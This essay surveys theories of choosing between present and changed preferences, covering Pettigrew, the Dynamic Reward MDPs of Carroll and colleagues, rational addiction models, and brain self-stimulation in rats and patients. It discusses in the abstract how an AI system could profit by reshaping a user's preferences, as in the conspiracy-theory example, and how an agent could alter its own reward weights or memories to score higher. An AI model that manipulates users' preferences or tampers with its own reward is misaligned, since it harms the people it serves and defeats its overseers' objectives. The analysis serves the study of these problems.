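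Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers several ways to put two selves on one scale:

- Give every self's worst outcome 0 and its best 1. This would stop the traveller from gaining by scaling up her drives, but it makes scores depend on what a person can imagine. Someone who thought of a new and worse form of torture would thereby raise the value of a lemon ice cream.
- Find outcomes that both selves value equally. The traveller may like chocolate ice cream as much as ever, but any complete outcome also includes whether she travels, and she now values that differently.
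- Ask her to imagine being each self and compare. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't do this for experiences that transform them.

Pettigrew himself proposes comparing differences. Suppose the traveller's old self gave a life of illness a score of 1. After the change, she might judge that she values settling more than she used to, by as much as she once valued travelling over illness. That difference was 5, so settling now scores 3 + 5 = 8. A similar judgement about travelling fixes the rest of the scale.

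This method relies on the changed self's memory of how strongly it used to want things, and an agent with access to its own settings might alter that memory too. A program could instead compare the raw numbers in its old and new reward functions, but it would then count doubling all its weights as an improvement.

### Dynamic Reward MDPs

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a formal model. They built it to study AI systems that influence people's preferences, such as recommender systems and chatbots. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A Dynamic Reward MDP has a whole family of reward functions R(θ), where θ stands for everything that affects the person's evaluations, including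 preferences, beliefs and emotions. Its transition rule covers both the world and the person:

probability of (next state, next θ), given (current state, current θ, action)

Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every θ that could come about. The traveller's choice is an example. Including θ in the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each step.

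In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would if an AI system turned him into a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new preferences. A system that maximizes the sum of these scores will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a single, irreversible change of preferences. If the system plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy makes the change whenever the changed person's average reward can exceed the best average available without the change. An agent that can multiply its own future rewards can meet this condition whenever it can get some positive reward.

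They compare eight objectives that such a system could pursue:

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early mistakes |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving the person's preferences beyond their natural course |
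| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, with their natural course left unchanged | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with no planning beyond it | Misses delayed costs, such as the loss of trust after clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

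ParetoUD first rules out any policy that is worse than inaction according to any set of preferences the person could have. From the rest, it selects a policy for which no alternative is better according to one set of preferences without being worse according to another.

Judging a change by initial reward is the same as judging it by current preferences, but it doesn't always preserve those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he scores every later step at −10. An agent that judges by its present drives could likewise accept losing those drives as a side effect of a life it now wants.

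When an agent changes its own drives, the meta level replaces the AI system and the base level's weights replace θ. The mathematics stays the same, so the ambiguity and the eight objectives carry over. But designers can choose an AI system's objective from outside, whereas the traveller already has one of the competing sets of preferences when she decides. Inaction is also harder to define for an agent that chooses its settings at every step, since leaving them alone is one of its choices.

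### Wanting to have a desire

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. People do have preferences about such changes, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires and considered essential to being a person. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Another addict might have the same craving and not care whether they act on it. On Frankfurt's account, people have free will when the desire they act on is the one they want to act on.

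By this standard, the traveller should change if she wishes she cared more about company, even though she currently prefers to travel. Her present self can approve the change without relying on the 8 her changed self would give.

Pettigrew objects that second-order desires can change along with the drives they concern. The traveller may be proud of her restlessness now but glad to have lost it once she has settled. Appealing to third-order desires could raise the same problem. He also sees no reason why the second-order desire should take priority. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C can become consistent by revising either opinion. Similarly, a traveller who wishes she were less restless could change her drives or give up the wish.

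Sometimes the second-order desire seems to be the one that should be removed. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient desires. If her second-order desire determined which desires she should keep, she would keep the ones her oppressive upbringing gave her.

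### Preferences that shrink to fit

If someone confiscates the traveller's passport, she has to settle, and her only choice is whether to change her drives. Her present self rates a settled life 3 whether or not she changes them, and her changed self would likewise rate it 8 in both cases, so neither has a reason to object to the change. If the self who lives that life scores it, the change raises the score from 3 to 8.

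Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, explains what is troubling about such cases. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences that adjust to the available options in this way adaptive preferences. The fox would surely have been better off with the grapes, but if satisfying desires were all that mattered, changing his desire would be just as good. And if preferences adapted completely, any policy would satisfy them, so they couldn't help anyone choose between policies. Elster adds that the fox's indifference can't justify keeping the grapes from him, because he became indifferent as a result of not being able to get them. Likewise, the traveller's later contentment would not excuse whoever took her passport.

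Elster does not object to character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires to fit the world, as Stoics and Buddhists try to do. But character planning is hard to distinguish from the formation of adaptive preferences. Colburn points out that whether the process is conscious isn't enough to separate them, because hunger and tiredness usually arise without conscious effort and nobody thinks they undermine autonomy. He proposes that adaptive preferences are bad when they depend on a covert influence, meaning an explanation that the person is necessarily unaware of. An agent that knowingly lowers the weight on an unreachable goal would pass this test, but one that learned to do so by trial and error, with no access to the reason, might not.

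The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Someone who comes to care less about what they can't have need not hold any false belief about it, unlike the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. He admits that the right kind of reflection is hard to specify, because people can endorse inconsistent preferences, but requiring them to know everything relevant would be too demanding.

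A change of drives may also cause the agent to approve of that change. Pettigrew discusses this problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. Paul and Cass Sunstein object that this test often gives the wrong answer when the nudge has changed people's values, since that change may be the only reason they approve. The same objection applies to letting the traveller's changed self decide.

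### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Pettigrew also rejects the standard that scores each moment by the preferences held at that moment. Under this standard, people should accept any change of values, however radical, if they would then get slightly more of what they had come to want. He asks what it would mean to value something if you were willing to accept such a change. The standard also seems too strict in other cases. Suppose a woman wants above all to have written a novel, but will stop caring about this by the time she finishes. She never gets what she wants while she still wants it, yet writing the book hardly seems irrational.

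He proposes that a person should choose as a collective of past, present and future selves. The value of a life is a weighted average of the scores given to it by the selves who exist in that life. If the traveller ignores her past selves, gives her present self a weight of α and gives her future self the rest, the values are

keep: 6α + 6(1 − α) = 6

change: 3α + 8(1 − α) = 8 − 5α

She should change if α is below 0.4. Bernheim and colleagues use the same kind of average to describe how people choose worldviews, whereas Pettigrew uses it to say how they should choose. Averaging still requires a common scale, because changing the 8 to 80 would raise the threshold for α from 0.4 to 0.96.

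Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a compromise shouldn't be further from anyone's scores than necessary. Suppose the present self scores travelling 6 and settling 3, while the changed self scores them 2 and 8. If we plot each pair of scores as a point, a compromise that takes the higher score for each life, (6, 8), is 5 units from the present self and 4 from the changed self. The simple average, (4, 5.5), is only about 3.2 from each. Pettigrew proves that for any compromise that isn't a weighted average, some alternative is closer to every self's scores. The proof assumes that disagreement should be measured by ordinary geometric distance, or by a measure that ranks distances in the same order, and he derives this assumption from five conditions.

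The proof doesn't settle how much weight each self should get, so Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that the theory gives limited practical guidance. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, for example because they share more of its memories and values. In one of his cases, this favours Fernando committing part of his pension to charity now, although he knows he will later want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri imagines the reverse case, in which Fernanda wants the portraits now and will later prefer charity. Closeness then favours the portraits, although it seems reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows her to give them more weight but doesn't require it. Burri doubts that any decision theory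 can do much better.

### What each standard permits

Some standards depend on what would happen if the traveller did nothing. The last column shows the case where her drives would immediately shift towards company unless she prevented it.

| Standard | Drives stay the same by default | Drives shift by default |
|---|---|---|
| Present self, or initial reward | Keep | Keep |
| Changed self | Change | Change |
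| Whoever lives each life, or real-time and final reward | Change, on the scale given | Change, on the scale given |
| Natural shifts | Keep | Change |
| Constrained real-time reward | Keep | Change |
| ParetoUD | Keep | Change |
| Second-order desires | Whichever drives she wants to have | Whichever drives she wants to have |
| Pettigrew's average | Change if α is below 0.4 | Change if α is below 0.4 |

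ParetoUD forbids the change in the first case because her present self would get 3 instead of 6. In the second case, it forbids her from preventing the change because her changed self would get 2 instead of 8.

Myopic reward depends on how her present self scores the first step alone, which the example doesn't specify. Privileged reward permits whichever life the chosen preferences rank higher. Colburn's and Bruckner's tests judge the new preference for settling rather than ranking the two lives. Colburn's would count against that preference if it depended on a covert influence, and Bruckner's would if she didn't endorse it on reflection.

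## Addiction as consumption that strengthens its own drive

People who take up smoking usually want cigarettes more after a few years than they did at the start. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) model this without any change in preferences, though smokers seem to have changed their own preferences by choosing to smoke. Smokers in the model foresee how strong the craving will become, and some smoke anyway because they expect it to be worth it.

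### How past use raises the pull of the next dose

Past use leaves behind a stock of physical and mental effects, S. If c is current use and d is the rate at which old effects wear off, then

change in S = c − d × S

For a harmful good, a larger stock of past consumption lowers wellbeing but increases how much one more dose adds to wellbeing. The user knows this and chooses the plan with the highest total wellbeing, discounting the future at rate σ. The full price of a dose is its market price plus the value of the harm it will do later.

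Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if using more now leads that person to use more later. Let P be the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the value of a dose, and A the speed at which harm accelerates as the stock grows. The condition is

(σ + 2d) × P > A

If each addition to the stock does more harm than the last, a larger stock raises both the value of the next dose and the future harm from it, and use goes up only if the value rises by more. Addiction is more likely when people are impatient, because they give future harm less weight, and when effects wear off quickly, because the harm fades sooner. With d = 0.5 and A = 1.1, for example, P must exceed 1 if σ is 0.1, but only 0.58 if σ is 0.9. The same condition applies to beneficial habits such as jogging, where the stock raises wellbeing.

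### A small example

In a simple model, a person takes one dose or none in each period and carries a stock S of past use. Half the stock wears off every period, and a dose adds 1 to the next period's stock. Each unit of stock lowers wellbeing by 9 per period, a dose raises it by 2 + 6S, and the discount factor is 0.8. Using makes the next dose more attractive and abstaining makes it less attractive, so the best plan is either to use in every period or to stop for good.

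| Stock now | Total wellbeing if she keeps using | Total wellbeing if she stops | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.8 | −14 | −12 | Stop |
| 1 | −15 | −15 | Either |
| 1.2 | −16 | −18 | Keep using |
| 2 | −20 | −30 | Keep using |

The threshold is a stock of 1. Two people who start close together on either side of it end up far apart:

| Period | User's stock | Value of her dose | Her wellbeing | Quitter's stock | Quitter's wellbeing |
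|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 9.2 | −1.6 | 0.8 | −7.2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 11.6 | −2.8 | 0.4 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 12.8 | −3.4 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 13.4 | −3.7 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Long run | 2 | 14 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Each dose becomes more valuable to the user as her life gets worse. She would have been better off never starting, but stopping now would leave her worse off than continuing.

In Becker and Murphy's main model, people can vary how much they use, and someone exactly at the threshold could stay there. But any small deviation would grow, so few people consistently use a little of a strongly addictive good. When past use raises the value of a dose strongly enough, the best level of use jumps at the threshold, as it does here. Becker and Murphy use this jump to explain why people end strong addictions by stopping abruptly.

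A temporary event can still push a person who foresees all this across the threshold. Suppose a non-user goes through two stressful periods in which a dose is worth 6 more than usual. Using in both periods and then continuing for life gives a total of −10 + 6 + 0.8 × 6 = 0.8, slightly better than abstaining. When the stress ends, her stock is 1.5 and she keeps using. Becker and Murphy apply this to American soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam, although most of them stopped after they came home.

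### Fixed preferences and a moving state

Becker and Murphy build on a 1977 paper by George Stigler and Becker, which also kept preferences stable and treated the effects of past consumption as a kind of capital. In the example, only S changes while the formula for wellbeing stays the same, much as hunger changes the value of food without changing the body's set point. The user can therefore adjust her drive only indirectly, raising the value of a dose by using the drug and lowering it by abstaining.

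A non-user and a heavy user with these preferences agree about everything, including that someone with a stock of 0 should abstain and someone with a stock of 2 should continue. The traveller's problem of choosing between an old and a new self therefore doesn't arise. But this agreement depends on assuming that a single scale measures wellbeing at every level of the stock, and the traveller's two selves had no common scale.

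Becker and Murphy argue that whether we call 2 + 6S a changing taste for the drug is more than a question of wording. In rival theories, an addicted personality and a sober one compete for control, and the sober one tries to restrict the other, for example by joining Alcoholics Anonymous. In their theory, a rational addict follows one consistent plan and has no reason to restrict her later choices. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. They argue that people in both groups will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits large enough compared with the short-term costs.

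### Learning, impatience and cues

The rational addict never regrets a decision. Orphanides and Zervos (1992), in *Rational addiction with learning and regret*, add uncertainty about whom the drug will harm. People start with beliefs about their own risk and update them as they use the drug. Suppose the drug is harmless to some people, for whom a lifetime of use is worth 50, while trying it means a loss of 10 for everyone else, and one dose reveals which group the user is in. Trying it is then worthwhile even at an 80% chance of harm, since 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = 2. Those it harms will regret trying it, although they chose well given their beliefs. People who think that "it could not happen to them" are the most likely to become addicted.

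*Myopia and Addictive Behaviour* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1998) presents another model, in which past use reduces concern for the future. Use therefore changes the discount factor, a motivational setting, as well as the value of the next dose. In the example, lowering the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.7 moves the threshold from 1 to 0.44, so a user who would otherwise have stopped continues.

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, keep Becker and Murphy's stock but give the user a bias towards the present:

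value = wellbeing now + k × (γ × wellbeing next period + γ² × wellbeing the period after + …)

When k is 1, this is ordinary discounting. At a stock of 0.8, a dose adds 6.8 now, and the use that follows costs 8.8 later, so a user with k = 1 stops. For a user with k = 0.7, the later cost counts as only 0.7 × 8.8 = 6.16, which is less than 6.8, so she takes the dose. One period earlier, she would have wanted to stop. This is the same reversal as in the choice between 10 on day 10 and 15 on day 11.

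Gruber and Köszegi cite signs of such a conflict. In one study, smokers who wanted to cut down tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. The students may simply have underestimated how hard it is to quit, but a consistent planner would have no reason to tear up money.

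*Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) treats some drug use as a mistake. In a "cold" mode, a person considers every option and its consequences. A familiar place or smell can trigger a "hot" mode, in which the person takes the drug regardless of their preferences. Past use makes cues more likely to trigger this mode. In the example, someone who stops at a stock of 0.8 is down to 0.4 a period later. If a cue then makes her use, her stock rises to 1.2, which is past the threshold, so she would now choose to continue even when thinking clearly.

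This theory fits the high rate of relapse. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% tried to, stopping for at least a day, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. The theory also explains why some people call their drug use a mistake even while they are using. Bernheim and Rangel also object to theories in which accumulated past use makes each dose more valuable, because many users keep taking a drug long after the high has faded.

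| Theory | Why people end up in a harmful addiction | Reason to restrict later choices | Preferences that judge the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | It was the best plan given their circumstances | None | The user's unchanging ones |
| Learning and regret | They underestimated their own risk | None | The same ones, with better information |
| Present bias | Each moment gives extra weight to itself | Yes, if they foresee the bias | The long-run ones |
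| Cue-triggered use | Cues override their preferences | Yes | Those of the cold mode |

The preferences used to judge a smoker's welfare affect how high a cigarette tax should be. Under rational addiction, the tax should cover only the harm smokers do to others. Gruber and Köszegi use long-run preferences and so also count the harm smokers do to themselves, which they put at about $30 a pack. Even a modest present bias then justifies a tax at least a dollar higher than under rational addiction. Gruber and Köszegi also show that a small tax would make each of a smoker's successive selves better off, so the case for some tax doesn't depend on which self's preferences are used.

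### What announced taxes reveal

If use today raises the value of use tomorrow, someone who expects to use less tomorrow has less reason to use today. In the example, a permanent tax of 1 per dose raises the threshold from 1 to 1.5. If the government announces the tax one period ahead, the threshold rises to 1.4 immediately. A user with a stock of 1.2 therefore quits on hearing the news, even though the price has not changed yet. A user who ignored the future would not react until the tax began.

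Becker, Grossman and Murphy tested this idea in 1994 and found that Americans bought fewer cigarettes in years before a price rise. Gruber and Köszegi point out that smokers could rarely have known about the price rises, since states had enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes at least a year before they took effect. They also note that the data recorded sales rather than smoking, and sales can rise before a tax because people stock up. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed for separate trends in each state, the result changed sign.

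Gruber and Köszegi looked at the months between the enactment of a cigarette tax and its start. Sales rose in that period. In California, they went from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before a tax increase, then fell to around 6. To measure smoking rather than sales, Gruber and Köszegi used birth records from 1989 to 1996, which note how much each mother smoked. An enacted tax that would raise the price by 10% reduced smoking by about 1.8% before it took effect, or 1.5% after allowing for state trends.

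This is good evidence against complete short-sightedness, at least among women about to give birth. Mothers may have underreported their smoking, although Gruber and Köszegi found no sign that tax announcements caused this. But present-biased users also cut back before a price rise if they see it coming, and the estimates were too imprecise to tell the two theories apart. The test therefore shows that smokers look ahead, but not that their plans are consistent. Foresight may also vary between people. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly.

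### An experiment with phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) announced a price change themselves and measured use directly. They recruited about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random quarter learned three weeks in advance that they would earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over a three-week period. Independently, a random 60% of participants could set daily time limits for their apps, and they couldn't immediately override most of these limits.

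The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while they lasted. The paid group still used the apps 19 minutes less per day than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Use today therefore raises use later. Participants knew this, because their forecasts of their app use after the payments closely matched their actual use.

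Although they predicted their habit correctly, they hardly allowed for it when deciding what to do. Cutting back early would have made the paid period easier, but use fell little, if at all, between the announcement and the first payments. The response was 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of habit formation.

The time limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, and 78% of people with access to them set limits that affected their use. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep this option for three weeks, although a consistent planner would pay nothing for it. They also underestimated their future use by about 4%, so they seem to have recognised most but not all of their self-control problem.

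Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing self-control problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than twice the effect of the limits because each day's lower use would weaken the habit on later days. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and the participants were volunteers early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers also guided them through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. Brookings (2026) published a brief on the experiment after a March 2026 decision held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive social media platforms.

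### A learning signal that never reaches zero

Neuroscientists have looked for the cause of addiction in the way the brain learns values. Normally, learning stops when the prediction error reaches zero. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposes that cocaine adds a surge of dopamine that learning can't cancel. Leaving out discounting, the error is the larger of

reward + next value − current value + surge

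and the surge alone. The error after taking the drug is therefore always positive.

Suppose a natural reward and a drug both give a reward of 1, the drug also produces a dopamine surge of 0.025, and the learning rate is 0.1. The value of the natural reward approaches 1 and stays there. After the drug's value reaches 1, it keeps rising by 0.0025 with each dose, or 2.5 over a thousand doses. The animal gradually comes to prefer the drug to larger natural rewards. Redish regards this as inherently irrational, since the value no longer reflects the reward the animal will get. He doubts that values really grow forever, and shows that the model behaves similarly if dopamine becomes less effective with each dose.

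The two theories differ on how users respond to prices. In Redish's model, users become less sensitive to price as they gain experience with the drug. Becker and Murphy predict that a lasting price change strongly affects demand for addictive goods in the long run.

Redish also predicted that cocaine would not show blocking. In blocking, an animal that already knows a tone predicts food learns little about a light later presented with the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. In Redish's model, cocaine always produces a positive error, so animals should learn about the light too. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in rats in 2007 and found blocking, since the rats that already knew the tone did not come to value the light. This counts against a surge that learning can never cancel, although a drug might still distort values in some other way. *A neurocomputational model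 for cocaine addiction* (2009) revises Redish's model by raising the threshold for reward after long exposure, and can account for blocking.

### Cocaine and a rising set point

Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, apply the theory that reward comes from moving an internal quantity closer to its set point. Cocaine is rewarding because it quickly raises one such quantity, perhaps the background level of dopamine, towards its set point. Each dose also raises the set point a little, and abstinence slowly lowers it.

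The model explains an experiment in which rats could give themselves cocaine. Rats with one hour of access a day kept their intake low and stable. Rats with six hours took more and more, until their intake was 200% higher than that of the other group. If, for illustration, the set point rises by 7 units for each hour with the drug and falls by 1 for each hour without it, a rat with one hour of access gains 7 units and loses them all before the next day. A rat with six hours gains 42, loses 18 and starts the next day 24 units higher. Gains and losses balance at three hours, as they did in the researchers' simulations, which predict that three-hour sessions will not cause escalation but will keep intake high in a rat that has already escalated.

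A higher set point also takes more cocaine to maintain, because the body eliminates more of the drug per hour at higher levels. When the researchers cut simulated access from six hours to one, intake fell gradually, as it does in rats, but the set point had not fully recovered after five weeks.

If we regard the set point as the animal's standard of what is good, drug use changes that standard. The escalated rat's level is far too high by the old set point, but a sober rat is in deficit by the new one. We could instead include the set point in Becker and Murphy's stock and say that the preferences stay fixed. The rat would behave the same way under both descriptions, so we can't determine from its behaviour which standard to use.

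Evidence on the set-point account is mixed. *The dark side of emotion* reports that rats with long access to cocaine needed stronger electrical stimulation of the brain before they found the stimulation rewarding, and that this change came before their cocaine intake rose. But Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, found that the drug's motivational pull (incentive salience) drove escalation, not a weakening of its effects. This fits poorly with set-point models, which treat tolerance as a result of the higher set point, as *The traps of adaptation* explains. However, Ramborger and colleagues measured tolerance to cocaine's effect on movement, which may differ from tolerance to its rewarding effect.

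### Where foresight helps

Foresight protects an agent best before the agent crosses the threshold. An agent that considered only the current period would take the first dose to gain 2 and end up with a lifetime total of −10, while one that looked ahead would abstain. Beyond the threshold, even an agent that looked ahead would continue. A payment of 2 would make stopping worthwhile for a user with a stock of 1.2, but a user with a stock of 2 would need 10.

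An agent can also keep its utility function unchanged, as the theorem on realistic agents predicts, and still become addicted in Becker and Murphy's sense. The drug's growing pull is part of the agent's state rather than its utility function, so protecting the utility function does not prevent addiction. The agent avoids addiction only if that function gives enough weight to the later harm.

If an agent foresees that present bias or cues will determine its later choices, it has to act in advance, as the participants who set limits on their phones did. Foresight helps less when the drug distorts the values the agent uses to make forecasts. In Redish's model, a planner that relied on its learned values would overestimate the benefit of every future dose, and looking further ahead would not correct the error.

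## Animals and people with direct control over a drive

A smoker strengthens the drive to smoke only as a side effect of smoking. An electrode wired to a switch gives much more direct control, because it lets an animal or a patient trigger a reward signal in the brain without getting anything the signal normally tracks. People can also take drugs to weaken a drive they don't want.

### Rats that could stimulate their own brains

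The psychologist James Olds discovered self-stimulation by accident. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he let a rat with an electrode in its brain wander an open field and gave it quarter-second shocks with a hand-held button. The rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received one.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, put 15 rats in a box with a lever that sent current to an electrode in the rat's brain. The result depended on where the electrode was. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, spent 75% to 92% of the time pressing steadily. When the lever no longer delivered current, they spent 21% or less. In a later survey of 76 sites in the rat brain, rats kept stimulating themselves at 36 sites and avoided stimulation at 11. Bursten and Delgado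 (1958), in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey*, reported the reinforcing effect in monkeys.

Food becomes less rewarding as an animal fills up, but direct brain stimulation may not lose its value in this way. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice with a light-sensitive protein in their dopamine cells could press one of two levers to activate those cells with five seconds of laser pulses. The mice quickly came to prefer that lever, and the researchers found no sign of satiety. The review *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979) notes that animals sometimes stimulate themselves to the point of exhaustion.

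Some rats chose stimulation over food they needed. In a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, rats could press a lever for food during only one hour a day. When a second lever delivered stimulation of the hypothalamus during the same hour, some rats pressed that lever so much that they starved.

But the outcome depends on how much work each reward requires. In 1981, Hursh and Natelson let rats work for both food and stimulation, and gradually raised the number of presses that each required. When both took few presses, the rats took a lot of stimulation. As the number rose, they cut back sharply on stimulation but kept eating nearly as much as before. The starving rats are therefore not evidence that stimulation always outweighs hunger. Laboratory rats also have little else to do, so a high rate of pressing in a bare cage is weak evidence of how stimulation would compete with the activities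 of a normal life.

### Patients with their own stimulators

Doctors sometimes implant electrodes to treat pain or movement disorders, and some patients can adjust the current themselves. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She had received it for chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations.

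Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report. At her worst, the patient used the stimulator all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She continued even though high settings disturbed her heart rhythm. At times she begged for her access to be limited, but each time she soon demanded the stimulator back.

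Her requests resemble the choices of an agent that prefers a reward of 15 on day 11 to a reward of 10 on day 10, but switches to the smaller reward when it becomes available. Whether the stimulator gave her what she wanted depends on which of her requests we count as what she wanted.

*Self-stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan et al., 2006) reports a milder case. A man with Parkinson's disease discovered that turning his stimulator off and on again gave him a "morphine-like" sensation, and he began doing it to get that feeling.

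Most patients with stimulators can't raise the current as they please, so they have to ask. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* discusses a 2012 paper, *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, about a man with severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, an area involved in reward. When his doctors tested higher voltages, he became overwhelmingly happy, and they settled on a lower one that relieved his symptoms. He later asked for a slightly higher setting to feel happier, and his doctor refused.

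The 2012 paper warns that a change of setting can turn a healthy good mood into mania. It finds no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make healthy people happier, but considers the benefits currently too uncertain and the risks and costs too high. In this case, the doctor rather than the patient decided the setting. This protected the patient from a level that might have impaired his judgement, but it also overruled a preference he expressed while he was well.

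Case reports like these show that compulsive self-stimulation can happen in people, but not how often. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases and have little reason to write about a patient who never adjusts the stimulation.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that "wanting" a reward and "liking" it are separate processes. Wanting is the pull that makes an animal seek the reward and work for it, while liking is the pleasure of getting it. A rat that presses a lever thousands of times may therefore want the result without enjoying it.

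Researchers measure liking separately by watching an animal's face. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Berridge and Robinson found that rats stopped seeking food after losing nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain, but still licked their lips at sugar. In a 1991 experiment, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat more by stimulating the hypothalamus. The rats showed no more signs of liking the food, and if anything more signs of disgust.

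Heavy self-stimulation is good evidence of wanting but weak evidence of pleasure. People can describe what they feel, and their descriptions vary. Robert Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) covers two patients and concludes that people will stimulate some brain areas at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient most often pressed a button that frustrated him. It made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing to try to grasp it. Portenoy's patient reported pleasure, at least at first. In her last two years of compulsive use, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and was almost completely inactive.

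The distinction between wanting and liking may also explain why some patients with Parkinson's disease take too much of their medication. In 2000, Giovannoni and colleagues described 15 patients who took far more dopamine medication than they needed to control their movement, even though the excess caused severe involuntary movements. In a small brain-imaging study in 2006, Evans and colleagues gave L-DOPA to patients with this problem and to others without it. The drug released more dopamine in the reward areas of the first group, and the size of the release was related to how much patients wanted the drug but not to how much they liked it. Some patients may also take extra doses because they dread the stiffness that returns when a dose wears off, so wanting more of the drug doesn't necessarily mean that it has distorted a drive.

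If wanting can increase without an increase in liking, how often an agent chooses a setting is a poor measure of how good the setting is for it. A meta level that rated settings by the number of lever presses would approve the setting that kept Heath's patient pressing, but it would not if it rated them by pleasure.

### Drugs that weaken a drive

People who want to drink less can take naltrexone. Alcohol causes the brain to release its own opioids, and naltrexone blocks the receptors they act on, which makes drinking less rewarding. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of several trials in which a long-acting injection of naltrexone reduced heavy drinking by about 1.2 days a month compared with placebo.

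The injection lasts about a month, so it also works as a commitment. Someone can choose it in a calm moment and can't reverse the decision when a craving comes. A daily pill gives less protection, because the person can skip it.

Semaglutide belongs to a newer group of drugs that imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal and some brain cells also make. Doctors prescribe these drugs for diabetes and obesity because they lower blood sugar and reduce appetite, and many patients noticed that they also drank less alcohol. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reports a survey of 2,009 American adults, 368 of whom had used such a drug. Nearly half of the users who drank when they started the drug said they cut back within three months. But the figure has no comparison group, and people who are trying to lose weight have other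 reasons to drink less.

Trials with a placebo group give better evidence. The table shows four of them in people with alcohol use disorder.

| Drug | Participants | Length | Completed | Heavy drinking days, compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exenatide, weekly injection | 127 seeking treatment | 26 weeks | 58 | No clear difference overall |
| Semaglutide, low-dose weekly injection | 48 not seeking treatment | 9 weeks | 42 | Fell more over time |
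| Semaglutide, full-dose weekly injection | 108 seeking treatment, all with obesity | 26 weeks | 88 | Fell by 4.1 more days a month |
| Semaglutide, daily tablet | 50 seeking treatment | 8 weeks | 47 | Fell more |

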